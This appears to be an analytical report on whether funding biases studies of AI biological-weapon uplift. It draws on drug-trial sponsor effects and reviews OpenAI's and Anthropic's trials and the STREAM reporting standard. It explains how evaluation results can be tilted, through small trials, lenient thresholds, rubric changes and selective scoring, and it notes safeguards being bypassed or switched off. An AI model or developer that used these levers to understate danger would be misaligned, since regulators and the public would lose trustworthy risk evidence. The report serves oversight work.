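Defenders answer that a motive for bias doesn't prove a finding wrong. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* gives the example of SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' safety practices. Its main funder, Jaan Tallinn, led an early investment round in Anthropic. Yet SaferAI publishes its methods and has cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5. Anthropic still ranks first, so readers could cite its ranking as evidence of bias or its lower score as evidence against it. Settling the question would require checking the ratings.

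Independent researchers often cannot check the results of an uplift study. The raw data may be too hazardous to release, the developer may have withdrawn the model, and repeating a laboratory trial is slow and expensive. Readers have more reason to consider who benefits from a result when they can verify less of it.

Defenders also point out that other funders have interests. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* says that disclosure and recusal can manage financial conflicts, but that political and ideological conflicts are harder to identify and contain. That difficulty matters for government-run studies.

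Philanthropic funders can also have financial ties to developers. Coefficient Giving, which funds SecureBio, gets much of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The couple moved a stake in Anthropic into a nonprofit. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*, citing Forbes, puts the stake at up to 0.8% of the company and says it could be worth over $7 billion. Moskovitz says the shares bring him no personal benefit, and Coefficient Giving's chief executive says they didn't go to his organisation. METR takes no money from developers, but Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, doubts its independence because of social ties, free use of models and access that Anthropic can revoke.

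A developer has a larger and more direct stake in its own leading model than a ministry has in attracting investment. Studies from several funders with different interests are also less likely to err in the same direction than studies that all depend on developers.

### Points in dispute

The two sides disagree about five questions:

1. Does money change results? Critics expect it to, because sponsored studies in medicine have tended to favour their sponsors. Developers have paid for too few uplift studies for anyone to measure this in AI, so both sides are extrapolating from other industries or from single cases.

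2. Can good design remove the bias? Registration and blinding limit what a sponsor can change once a study is under way, but the sponsor may have chosen the question before that. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, records a compromise that some participants favoured: developers produce the basic risk analysis, and outsiders use independent information to challenge or extend it.

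3. Who controls publication? Anthropic and many critics agree that outside evaluators should be free to publish. It is harder to agree on who may withhold details that could help an attacker.

4. Who should pay? Many critics would accept developers' money if someone else chose the evaluator. Some developers have moved towards them. When Anthropic announced that it would pay the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside the company, it said that pooled or government funding would be better, as Stanciuc reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026). The remaining dispute is about who chooses, and what to do until a pooled fund exists.

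5. Does disclosure restore trust? Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, examined a 19-page standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of 12 research organisations. It asks whether evaluators work for the developer at the time of the evaluation, but not whether they left recently or have a job offer pending. The journal *PNAS*, by comparison, treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant. A form also can't remove an evaluator's worry about losing access to the next model. For Bak-Coleman, in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), independence depends on whether a reasonable outsider would see the evaluator as free from undue influence. By that test, full disclosure can rightly lower trust in a study, and an evaluator with a serious conflict should turn down the work.

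## What sponsorship does to results in medicine and other industries

Medicine has the best evidence on whether a sponsor's money changes results. Companies have paid for thousands of drug trials, and governments and charities have paid for many others, so researchers can compare the two. They have found a sponsor effect, meaning that studies funded by a sponsor that has a stake in the outcome favour that sponsor more often than other studies do.

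### How large the sponsor effect is

The standard measurement comes from *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review led by Andreas Lundh for Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence. It pooled results from 75 papers that each compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with other studies. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to report that the product worked (95% interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach an overall conclusion in its favour (1.19 to 1.51). If 60 of every 100 other studies found that a drug worked, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 76 of every 100 industry-sponsored studies did.

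The usual measures of methodological quality don't explain the gap, so scoring trials on a standard quality checklist wouldn't reveal its cause. Lundh and colleagues found no difference in how industry-sponsored and other studies assigned patients to groups, concealed the assignments, followed patients up or selected outcomes to report. Industry-sponsored studies reported adequate blinding more often.

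Lisa Bero, the review's senior author, called it "definitive evidence" of bias, according to Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017). That is stronger than the review's own ratings of the evidence, which were moderate quality for results and low quality for conclusions.

Comparisons like these also can't rule out the innocent explanation that companies pay to test the drugs they have good reason to think are better. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, addressed this problem by finding trials that compared the same antidepressants or antipsychotics but had different funders. For example, Wyeth alone funded 14 trials of its antidepressant Effexor against Eli Lilly's Prozac, and Effexor did better in 12 of them. It did better in only one of the three trials with other funding.

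Across all the drugs, a drug's advantage over the alternatives in its trial looked 49% larger when its manufacturer was involved. Part of this difference came from trials in which rival companies tested the same pair of drugs and each had a reason to favour its own. When Oostrom used only drug pairs that at least one group without a commercial stake had also tested, the figure was 39%. The 39% figure is the closer comparison for AI, where the alternative to a developer's study is usually a study by a university, a charity or a government.

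Evidence from other fields is thinner. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias* examined reviews of artificially sweetened drinks and body weight. Three of the four reviews with sweetener-industry sponsors had favourable results, compared with one of the 23 without industry sponsors. The confidence interval for the ratio of these two proportions runs from about 2 to 127, so the direction of the difference is clear but its size is very uncertain.

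One exception is animal research on statins, the cholesterol-lowering drugs. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found larger benefits in studies without industry money than in industry studies. One plausible reason is that a company uses animal results to decide whether to pay for human trials, so an exaggerated result would cost it money. AI developers also use uplift studies to make their own decisions, and a developer that fears a disaster involving its model has some reason to want an accurate answer.

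### How sponsors get favourable results

Oostrom found that drug companies made their drugs look good by testing them against weak competitors. The 49% figure excludes this effect because it compares trials of the same pair of drugs, so the choice of competitor adds to the sponsor effect in ordinary trials. The effect of such choices is easiest to see when several companies study the same question. In *When Are Statins Cost-Effective in Cardiovascular Prevention?*, every company-sponsored study concluded that the sponsor's statin was good value, including against competing statins, and these conclusions are unlikely to all be right.

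Selective publication seems to explain more of the sponsor effect than any measurable feature of the trials' design. Oostrom had data on 77 unpublished trials and found that the link between a good result and publication was much stronger for sponsored drugs. Adding those trials shrank the sponsor effect by about 20%. Many more unpublished trials probably exist, and Oostrom estimated that including them would remove 50% to 90% of the effect, depending on how many were assumed to exist. These estimates rest on strong assumptions, mainly that the unseen trials resemble the 77. Measurable features such as dosage, trial length and patients' age explained only about 4% of the effect, although that estimate is also very uncertain.

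Unwelcome findings about harm can go unreported in the same way. The James Lind Library, a history of how researchers test treatments, describes a comparison of 274 Danish trial protocols from the 1990s with the reports that followed. Trials with higher rates of significant harms were less likely to report them publicly, though the investigators denied suppressing anything.

Sponsored studies also tend to draw conclusions that go further than their data. The Cochrane team found that conclusions matched results about 17% less often in industry studies than in others. In the animal experiments on statins, industry studies found smaller benefits than the others, yet 18 of 19 reached favourable conclusions, compared with 21 of 28 of the others. The difference in conclusions could be due to chance, but the pattern is a reason to read the results table before the abstract.

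### A case from the chemical industry

Drug companies usually want to show a benefit, while chemical companies, like AI developers, usually want to show little harm. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Example of Funder Influence on Health Research* (2023), the public health researcher David Michaels described the case of PFOA, a chemical that contaminated drinking water. In 2002 West Virginia set a safe level of 150 parts per billion in drinking water, on the recommendation of a consulting firm hired by the manufacturer, DuPont. DuPont's internal limit was 150 times lower.

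Between 2005 and 2013 independent scientists studied workers and residents exposed to PFOA, and found probable links with kidney cancer, testicular cancer, thyroid disease and other conditions. In 2014 3M, which Minnesota was suing over contaminated water, hired the consulting firm Exponent to review the published research. Exponent concluded that the evidence did not support a causal link between cancer and PFOA or a related chemical, PFOS. 3M settled the lawsuit for $850 million. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) later advised a limit of 70 parts per trillion, about 2,000 times stricter than West Virginia's, and in 2022 it cut the level for PFOA to 0.004 parts per trillion.

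Exponent did not need to invent data, because studies of exposed people rarely prove cause beyond dispute. A reviewer who demands enough proof can nearly always report that the evidence falls short. Tobacco companies had deliberately used doubt decades earlier, and one of their internal memos included the line "doubt is our product". Michaels, a long-standing critic of such consulting firms, chose his examples to make a point, so they don't show how often this happens.

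### What reforms have achieved

From July 2005 the leading medical journals refused to publish new trials unless researchers had registered them before enrolling patients. Oostrom found that the sponsor effect was significantly smaller afterwards. It was also smaller among registered trials than unregistered ones, though this difference was less certain. Registration probably explains part of the decline, but Congress also passed a law in 2007 that required many trials to report their results, and attitudes to transparency were changing. The available data can't separate these causes.

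Registering a trial doesn't ensure that its results become public. Oostrom could find results in the data for only 23% of 163 antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010. One 2020 estimate put compliance with the reporting law below 50%, and the government had never fined anyone for breaking it.

Mandatory disclosure has done less. Medical journals often fail to enforce their own rules on disclosing the sponsor's role, according to TranspariMED (2017), a campaign for transparent trials, in its summary of the Cochrane review. Disclosures also get lost when someone combines studies. *Reporting of financial conflicts of interest in meta-analyses of drug trials* examined 29 meta-analyses, which pool the results of many trials, and found that none of the journals that published them asked authors to report who had funded the pooled trials. A regulator who relies on a summary of uplift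 studies could easily miss who funded them.

The Health Effects Institute is a more ambitious reform because it changes who controls the research. In 1977 the US Clean Air Act required vehicle companies to test the health effects of their emissions. This led to what the institute calls "dueling, defensive science", with regulators and manufacturers on opposing sides. In 1980 the EPA and the manufacturers began to fund the institute together. Both sides have to agree on its board, but the board appoints the scientific committees without their approval. One committee chooses the studies by open competition, and a separate one reviews the results.

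The arrangement faced a serious test in the late 1990s. In 1997 the government set pollution standards using two studies that linked fine particles in the air to higher death rates, and lawmakers and industry groups then questioned the studies. The institute chose a team to reanalyse the data, though the result could have embarrassed either funder, and in 2000 the team confirmed the original findings, according to the Health Effects Institute's *HEI Annual Report 2025*. Reanalysis can also be used to discredit research, depending on who controls it. Michaels describes how consultants for diesel engine manufacturers took data from government studies of lung cancer in miners, changed the parameters and turned a positive result into a negative one.

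Jointly funded research can still be slow. GAO's *Air Quality Standards*, a 1986 report by the auditors who work for Congress, found that six years after its launch the institute had completed only four projects and had 49 under way. That pace could be a problem for studies of AI models, which developers replace every few months. The balance of funding can also shift. EPA grants for the institute's main air pollution programme fell from $4.3 million to $2.2 million in the year to June 2025, while industry contributions stayed at about $5.3 million. But the EPA hasn't withdrawn. Its separate contracts for energy research more than doubled, to $5.1 million, and HigherGov, a database of government awards, lists a grant towards the institute's plan for 2025 to 2030.

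### Whether the amount and type of sponsorship matter

Outside evaluators' arrangements with AI developers range from free use of models to payment for their work. Medicine offers little evidence on which of these arrangements are risky. Bastian's *There's Still Too Much Uncertainty About Conflict of Interest Bias* cites a 2022 review by Scott Graham and colleagues that found no adequate studies of how the size of sponsorship affects results, and very few of how the type does. The Cochrane review doesn't define sponsorship precisely, and nobody has updated it since 2017.

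Graham and colleagues found one study of trials in which a company supplied only the drug, which is the nearest medical equivalent to free model access. The study found no effect on the trials' results, but it was too small to rule one out.

*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* looked at 409 industry-sponsored trials. Results favoured the sponsor in 92% of those funded only by industry and 80% of those that also had other funding. A second funder may restrain the first, or companies may pay the whole cost of trials they expect to favour them and share the cost of riskier ones. Either way, 80% is still high, so the presence of a second funder is a weak reason to stop questioning the first one's influence.

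### Industry influence on AI research

Studies of industry influence on AI research have mostly counted papers, funding and citations. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, 2025) analysed about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022. Industry-funded papers grew in number and citation impact, and were more insular in what they cited. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) found a conflict of interest in about one in three peer-reviewed papers on language processing, the field that produced chatbots, but took no position on whether this was harmful.

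*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) compares technology companies' funding of research on AI ethics with tobacco companies' funding of health research. It argues by analogy and doesn't measure any change in results. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) points out that a 2024 article on how to base AI policy on evidence had 17 authors, five of whom had ties to companies, including Meta, that the article did not disclose. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (2023), however, cites older research in which academics with industry funding published more and could take up more novel topics.

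None of these works measures a sponsor effect in AI, because none compares the answers that sponsored and independent researchers reach on the same question. Too few uplift studies exist to measure the effect among them yet. If 60% of independent uplift studies favoured developers, and sponsored studies did so 1.27 times as often (the ratio found in medicine), researchers would need about 130 studies of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Paskov and colleagues discussed 16 studies with their interviewees, and not all of those were about biology.

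### What carries over to uplift studies

Sponsorship probably influences AI research in the same ways as medical research, because AI developers control many of the same choices as drug companies. The figures from medicine on how often studies find a benefit don't apply to biological uplift, because uplift is a harm. The Cochrane review is least informative about harms, the kind of outcome that matters most here, and pooled only four papers on them. Industry studies reported favourable harm results 1.37 times as often as other studies, but the confidence interval of 0.64 to 2.93 is compatible with a large sponsor effect, no effect or an effect in the opposite direction.

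The problem is also worse for uplift studies because a developer that wants to avoid safeguards benefits from a null result (no significant difference between the groups), and small or badly run studies easily produce one.

Suppose that 10% of people can complete a laboratory task with the internet alone and 20% can do it with a certain model. The table gives the probability that a trial with two groups of equal size would find no significant difference. In the last column, half of the people with the model barely use it, perhaps because nobody showed them how, and succeed no more often than the internet group.

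| People in the trial | Chance of a null result, well run | Chance of a null result, half barely use the model |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 71% | 89% |
| 200 | 49% | 81% |
| 400 | 20% | 67% |
| 800 | 2% | 43% |

A developer that paid for the 100-person trial would have about a 70% chance of a reassuring headline about a model that doubles people's success rate. If 5 of 50 people succeeded without the model and 10 of 50 with it, exactly matching the true rates, the difference would still not be statistically significant. Poor training is almost as harmful as a small sample, raising the chance of a null result in a 400-person trial from 20% to 67%.

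Running a smaller trial doesn't make a worthless drug more likely to look effective. The usual test for significance limits false positives to a fixed rate, so a worthless drug will come out significantly better about 2.5% of the time whether the trial has 100 patients or 10,000. A drug company would need 40 trials on average to get one such result by luck, and it would have to hide the other 39. The test doesn't limit false negatives in this way, and they become more common as the trial shrinks.

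So the reforms that helped in medicine would help less here. Registration and full publication make it hard to hide a trial, but a developer could register a 100-person trial, run it honestly, publish every number and still be likely to get a null result. Running several small trials doesn't fix this if readers only count how many found an effect. Three independent 100-person trials of the model in the example would all give null results about 36% of the time, and a reviewer could then write, accurately, that no study had found significant uplift. The review by Peppin and colleagues relied on a similar count of three studies. Pooling the data from all three trials would work better, giving about a 68% chance of detecting the effect.

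A more promising rule is to count a study as reassuring only if its confidence interval excludes a level of uplift set in advance. Medical researchers use this approach to show that a new drug is no worse than an old one. Suppose the limit is a doubling of the success rate, and the model is harmless, so that 10% of people succeed with or without it. A 100-person trial would typically give an interval that extends above a tripling, so the developer couldn't claim reassurance. The trial would need about 600 people to have an 80% chance of excluding a doubling, which would cost more than $7 million at the Active Site trial's cost per person.

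## Studies that developers run on their own models

The largest of the main developer-run uplift studies had 100 participants, far fewer than 600, and Anthropic's best-known trial compared groups of eight to ten. Anthropic and the developer that ran the largest study both published enough to show whom they hired and what they measured. Anthropic also showed how its staff used the results to decide on safeguards.

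### OpenAI's study of GPT-4

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes an experiment with 50 biologists who had doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each group to use only the internet and the other half to use GPT-4 as well. Each person had up to five hours to answer five research questions about different stages of a biological attack. The questions tested whether people could find and write down information, and nobody did laboratory work.

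OpenAI hired the consultancy Gryphon Scientific to write the tasks and the marking scheme, train the participants and grade the answers. The human graders didn't know which answers came from participants with access to GPT-4. OpenAI published its data but withheld the full list of tasks and the marking scheme, because they could help an attacker.

On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 raised the biologists' average accuracy score by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. Average completeness scores rose by 0.82 and 0.41 points, respectively. OpenAI called this "at most a mild uplift" and reported that none of the differences was statistically significant.

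The students' smaller gain is hard to interpret because OpenAI gave the biologists a version of GPT-4 that answers dangerous questions, but gave the students the public version. About 10% of the students' conversations included a refusal or a technical error, compared with 1% of the biologists'. Neither version could browse the web or run code, so the study may also have underestimated what a better-equipped user could do.

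OpenAI's finding of no significant difference depends on how it counted its tests. It compared people with and without GPT-4 on five outcomes for each of five tasks, separately for biologists and students, which makes 50 comparisons. If GPT-4 had no effect, a 5% significance threshold would still produce two or three significant results by chance. OpenAI therefore applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of comparisons. It added in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had been the only comparison.

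If OpenAI corrected for all 50 comparisons, the significance threshold fell from 5% to 0.1%. With 25 people in each group, the gap between groups would then have to be nearly twice as large to count as significant. If GPT-4 truly raised the biologists' scores by 0.6 standard deviations, a moderate effect, an uncorrected test would detect it about 67% of the time and the corrected test about 14%.

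The psychologist Gary Marcus argued that the correction was a mistake, though probably an inadvertent one. Researchers use it when they search through many outcomes without a clear hypothesis, but OpenAI had an obvious one, that the model makes people more accurate. He is right that a single test suits the question policymakers were asking.

Marcus's other evidence is weaker. He points out that on one task 4 of 25 biologists with GPT-4 scored at least 8 out of 10, compared with 1 of 25 without it. But if five of the 50 would have scored that high anyway, random assignment would put at least four of them in the GPT-4 group about 17% of the time. He also notes that the biologists with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks, which would happen 1 time in 32 if each task were an independent coin flip. But the same people did all five tasks, so the results weren't independent, and a group that happened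 to contain stronger biologists would probably have done better on all of them.

Choosing the single test after seeing the data would also have been discretionary. A registered plan that named the main outcome would have avoided the dispute. OpenAI disclosed the alternative result and warned that significance tests are designed to prevent false alarms, when missing a danger may be much worse. Press coverage had less room for such caveats. Semafor's *GPT-4 only makes it slightly easier to create a bioweapon, OpenAI says* quoted Gizmodo's suggestion that the company wanted to ease policymakers' concerns.

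Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, raised a separate problem with the scoring. Participants who missed an early step got no credit for later steps, so someone who got everything else right could score about the same as someone who knew nothing. This rule hides partial help from the model, which could be enough for a group with one member who knows the missing step. The rule still makes some sense, since a real attempt would also fail at that step. Walsh also expected a perceived conflict of interest to "linger" over company-funded studies meant to inform governance, though he acknowledged that outsiders would struggle to get the same access.

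No release decision depended on OpenAI's study. GPT-4 had already been on sale for months, and the company hadn't decided how much uplift would require action. It planned to use the data to choose the size of future studies. Eighteen months later, the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers and credited only Anthropic with such a trial. The comparison seems to cover only recent models, since it leaves out OpenAI's study and a trial of Meta's Llama 3 that Ho and Berg mention.

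### Anthropic's planning trials

Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 before releasing it in May 2025. Participants had up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group used only the internet, and the others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Two contracting firms, SepalAI and Mercor, supplied the participants, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

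According to Anthropic's system card, the internet-only group scored 25% on average. People with Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released at the same time, scored 42%, and people with Opus 4 scored 63%. Anthropic reported these scores as 1.70 and 2.53 times that of the internet-only group. Every participant's plan still contained at least one critical failure.

Anthropic's own analysis treated a ratio of 2.8 or less as an acceptable risk and a ratio of 5 or more as a significant additional risk. Opus 4's ratio was in the acceptable range. Anthropic still added stronger safeguards, because the rule in its *Activating ASL3 protections* requires them unless it has shown that a model is far enough below the threshold.

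Anthropic released Sonnet 4 without the stronger safeguards. The model's score came from an earlier version, which Anthropic said was probably less capable than the released one, so the result probably made the released model look safer than it was. Anthropic knew of this weakness but released the model before correcting it. The company planned more testing but did not expect it to change the decision about safeguards.

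The planning trial was one of several tests of Opus 4, and their results pointed in different directions.

| Test | Level Anthropic set | Opus 4's result |
|---|---|---|
| Planning trial | 2.8 times or less is acceptable, 5 times or more is a significant added risk | 2.53 times |
| First multi-step virology task | Below 50% rules out concern, above 80% confirms it | 83% |
| Second multi-step virology task | Same as the first | 72% |
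| Virology Capabilities Test (troubleshooting questions) | Experts' average of 22.1% | Above it |
| Weapons knowledge questions | Match or beat experts on more than 80% of questions (27 of 33) | 17 of 33 |
| LAB-Bench (general laboratory questions) | Match people on all four parts | Three of four |

Opus 4 passed the level of concern on the first virology task and on the Virology Capabilities Test. Anthropic gave the second result little weight because the previous model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had also beaten the experts, and it considered the test too easy to be informative by then. On the knowledge questions, Opus 4 did slightly worse than its predecessor, but Anthropic thought that human grading had made those scores unreliable. Both judgements are reasonable, but they show that comparing scores with the levels in the table wasn't enough, because staff also had to decide which results deserved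 weight.

Deloitte did much of the outside work for Anthropic. It graded the plans, wrote the 33 knowledge questions, helped build the virology tasks and had its biosecurity staff question the models for three days. A firm with this much work from one client has a reason to keep the client happy. Its staff nevertheless reported that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in some parts of the process, although finding no such increase would have saved Anthropic money.

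Anthropic also ran a laboratory trial in 2024, which it described in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025). Eight people attempted basic laboratory procedures, some with Claude and some with only the internet. The company saw no sign of uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well, which left the model little room to help. The trial was also too small to show much. If four people had used Claude and all had succeeded, compared with one of the other four, the difference would still not have been statistically significant.

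Anthropic said that this laboratory study was not strong evidence either way, although a company looking for reassurance could have presented it as finding no uplift. Anthropic concluded that hands-on skill might be less of an obstacle to novices than many experts think, and it helped pay for the much larger Active Site trial.

### Choices that could have changed the Opus 4 result

The Opus 4 planning trial shows how much can depend on the decision rule. The system card gives each average a margin of about 13 percentage points, but Anthropic doesn't explain what the margin represents. On the most favourable reading, it is the standard deviation, the typical spread of individual scores. With nine people per group, the 95% interval for Opus 4's ratio would then be about 1.7 to 3.7. If the margin is instead a 95% interval for the average, the interval for the ratio is wider.

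A developer could reasonably decide to add safeguards only if the best estimate is above the threshold of 2.8. Under that rule, it would add none for an estimate of 2.53. It could also reasonably decide to add safeguards unless the whole interval is below 2.8, in which case it would add them based on the same data. Anthropic's decision was closer to the second rule. A company using the first rule with the same data and threshold could have released Opus 4 without the extra protection and still described the trial accurately.

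The estimate was also sensitive to individual scores. If one of the nine people in the internet-only group had scored about 23 percentage points lower, the group's average would have been 22.5% instead of 25%, and the ratio would have been 2.8.

Changes to the grading had an even larger effect. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, it reported an uplift of about 2.1, according to the LessWrong post *Anthropic releases Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking*. The Opus 4 system card gives 1.53 for the same model, after Deloitte updated the rubric. If the old rubric had raised Opus 4's ratio by the same proportion, that ratio would have been about 3.5, well above the acceptable level. The new rubric may well be better, and the change may have affected the two models differently, but readers can't check either because Anthropic published neither version of the rubric.

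Developers also choose whether to report a model's average score or its best one. On a set of questions about unusual biological engineering, Opus 4 scored 0.45 on average and 0.81 when only the best of 30 attempts at each question counted. Anthropic preferred the average, arguing that an attacker couldn't tell which of the 30 answers was right. But the 83% in the table for the first virology task is a best-of-five score. The average would have been lower, and by that measure Opus 4 might not have clearly failed the test.

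Anthropic mostly used its discretion cautiously in the main decision on Opus 4, so the outcome isn't evidence that the company's financial interest distorted the result. But the case shows that a less cautious company could have reached the opposite conclusion without breaking any rule it had published.

### Human trials and expert judgement since Opus 4

Anthropic has since shifted its attention from novices to trained people. The contents list of its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 no longer includes the weapons-acquisition trial. It lists a virology uplift trial for the next threshold up, which concerned help for experts and state weapons programmes. Participants with PhD-level training scored 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5 as with the internet alone. The card for Claude Opus 4.6 lists an uplift trial on creative biology.

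Anthropic's shift away from novice trials made sense for the company. Once it had applied safeguards on the assumption that its best models could help novices, another trial could only show that the safeguards were unnecessary. But outsiders now get fewer new measurements of how much a model helps a novice, which is the risk that most of the public debate is about.

Anthropic was still running human trials in spring 2026, when it tested Claude Mythos Preview. People using the model to write virology protocols made 4.3 critical errors on average, compared with 6.6 with Opus 4.6 and 5.6 with the older Opus 4.5, according to hugobowne's summary of the system card. The higher error count with the newer Opus model may just reflect small groups. Nobody produced a complete protocol. In a second trial, participants planned a catastrophic attack, and the graders found no plan that was both much improved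 by the model and likely to succeed.

These trials only measure written plans, and the second depends heavily on the graders' judgment of what is likely to succeed. The other tests were less reassuring. Mythos Preview scored 0.81 and 0.94 on the two virology tasks, both above the 0.80 level, and 57% on the Virology Capabilities Test, where experts average 22%.

Anthropic's recent system cards divide chemical and biological weapons risk into two categories. "CB-1" covers help with making known weapons, and "CB-2" covers help with making novel ones. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, along with a more restricted version called Claude Fable 5. It assumed that Mythos 5 had CB-1 abilities and judged that the model did not reach CB-2. Anthropic called the CB-2 finding "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and said that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly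 help well-resourced attackers.

Anthropic made the same pair of judgements about its next models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, describes the model as no more capable overall than Fable 5. In its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, the company again expressed some uncertainty about CB-2.

Comparing each model with the previous one is quick, but any error in the judgement about Fable 5 could carry over to its successors. Anthropic had itself warned of this "boiling frog" problem in the Opus 4 system card.

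A novel weapon is also much harder to test for than a known one. Researchers can grade a plan for a known agent against a correct answer, but they have no such answer for a new design, and building the weapon to see whether it works would be unacceptable. The highest-stakes decisions therefore depend more on expert judgement. The outside reviewers of the Mythos 5.1 assessment objected to this reliance.

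In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Anthropic says its assessments show that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor "significant uplift", meaning abilities the person could not get anywhere else. This admission goes against the company's interest, although the same post explains why it wants more biologists to have access. A regulator would still need to know whether the claim is based on a controlled trial, a benchmark or staff opinion, because these support very different degrees of confidence.

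Outside organisations check parts of this work. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation helped test Opus 4.5 for biological risks. SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra for OpenAI, but its tests involved no novices. Evaluators also have discretion in how they score benchmarks. In a pre-release test of another model, SecureBio compared it with Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4, which refuse between 35% and 90% of the questions in some of SecureBio's biology tests. Counting refusals as wrong answers would understate those two models' knowledge. SecureBio left refusals out, which comes closer to showing what someone could learn by getting around the safeguards.

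A cautious verdict also reduces risk only if the company applies the safeguards. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that 133 million exchanges with contractors had run without its bioweapon filters over 11 months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company also downgraded the safety verdict it had given itself in February. Outsiders learned of both because Anthropic chose to report them.

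### What outsiders can tell from the published tests

Ho and Berg examined the biological risk tests of eight developers in June 2025. Anthropic described ten tests for Opus 4, and OpenAI described four for its o3 and o4-mini models, with less detail on each. Google DeepMind and Meta reported even less. Ho and Berg found no published information on whether xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek had run any such tests. OpenAI's biology section was also shorter than in its reports on earlier models.

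Outsiders can criticise Anthropic's thresholds, margins and rubric because Anthropic wrote about them, but a developer that reports nothing gives critics no numbers to dispute. Readers who judge companies by the flaws they can see will therefore penalise the most open ones, which gives developers an incentive to disclose less.

Ho and Berg concluded that, for most tests other than public benchmarks, readers could do little more than trust the company. They accepted that developers have to withhold some details for safety, but doubted that this explained all the gaps. It would not help anyone make a weapon to know the range of possible scores in the Opus 4 planning trial, who probed a model, or how much effort testers put into bringing out its full ability.

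Public benchmarks are easier to interpret, but they vary in quality. Ho and Berg consider the Virology Capabilities Test the most informative of the three in common use, because it covers practical problems whose answers are hard to look up. They think many questions in another, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, resemble those in a science quiz. One part of LAB-Bench tests whether models can spot errors inserted into published laboratory instructions, although a real attacker could look up the correct version.

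Comparing companies is also hard. When Ho and Berg wrote, o4-mini was about as capable overall as Opus 4, but outsiders could not tell how o4-mini would have done in Anthropic's planning trial. If one company ran a demanding trial and added safeguards, while a competitor with an equally capable model ran only easy benchmarks, the published results could make the competitor's model look safer.

Overall, Ho and Berg concluded that the tests did not provide strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to develop biological weapons, mainly because the tests revealed so little. They did not find this reassuring, because the danger was still plausible.

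### The STREAM reporting standard

McCaslin and colleagues wrote the STREAM reporting standard to address the problem of missing detail. They consulted 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies. Their guidance on human uplift studies is only preliminary, but most of the questions they ask about benchmarks apply to those studies too. They cite the Opus 4 planning trial as valuable work that is less useful if outsiders can't examine its method.

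The first group of items concerns the purpose of a test. A developer should explain which threat the test relates to, give an example question and answer, and state what result would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous ability. The last item matters most for bias, because a company that hasn't set a threshold in advance can decide what counts as alarming after it sees the score. Anthropic published thresholds for the planning trial, but OpenAI had none for its 2024 study.

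The second group covers how the developer built and graded the test. The developer should report the number and type of questions, who wrote the marking criteria and who the graders were. If the graders were human, it should also report how often they agreed. Anthropic named Deloitte as the grader of its planning trial, but gave no figure for agreement. If two graders would often give the same plan very different scores, part of the 2.53 ratio could be noise. A developer that uses a language model as the grader should name the model and say whether anyone compared its marks with a person's.

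When developers describe the type of question they used, readers can also see whether a familiar test has changed. For its o3 report, OpenAI turned a multiple-choice LAB-Bench test into an open-ended one to make it harder and more realistic. The change may be an improvement, but harder tests produce lower scores, and a reader who compared these with older multiple-choice results could wrongly conclude that the model knew less.

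Under the third group, developers should report the exact version of the model, the safeguards that were active and the methods testers used to get its best performance. Reporting the version would help readers notice a problem like the outdated version of Sonnet 4. Removing safeguards isn't always enough to reveal a model's full ability. On one virology task, Anthropic found that the finished versions of its models did better than the versions without safeguards, so a company that tested only the versions without safeguards would have underestimated its models.

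Under the fourth group, a developer should report representative scores, such as the average and the maximum, along with a measure of uncertainty, the number of runs and results under alternative conditions. A developer that does this can't publish only the more flattering of 0.45 and 0.81. Under the fifth, it should report who was in the human comparison group, how it recruited them and how well they performed. A model looks weaker when compared with strong experts than with tired or poorly paid ones, and vague phrases like "above human average" hide the difference.

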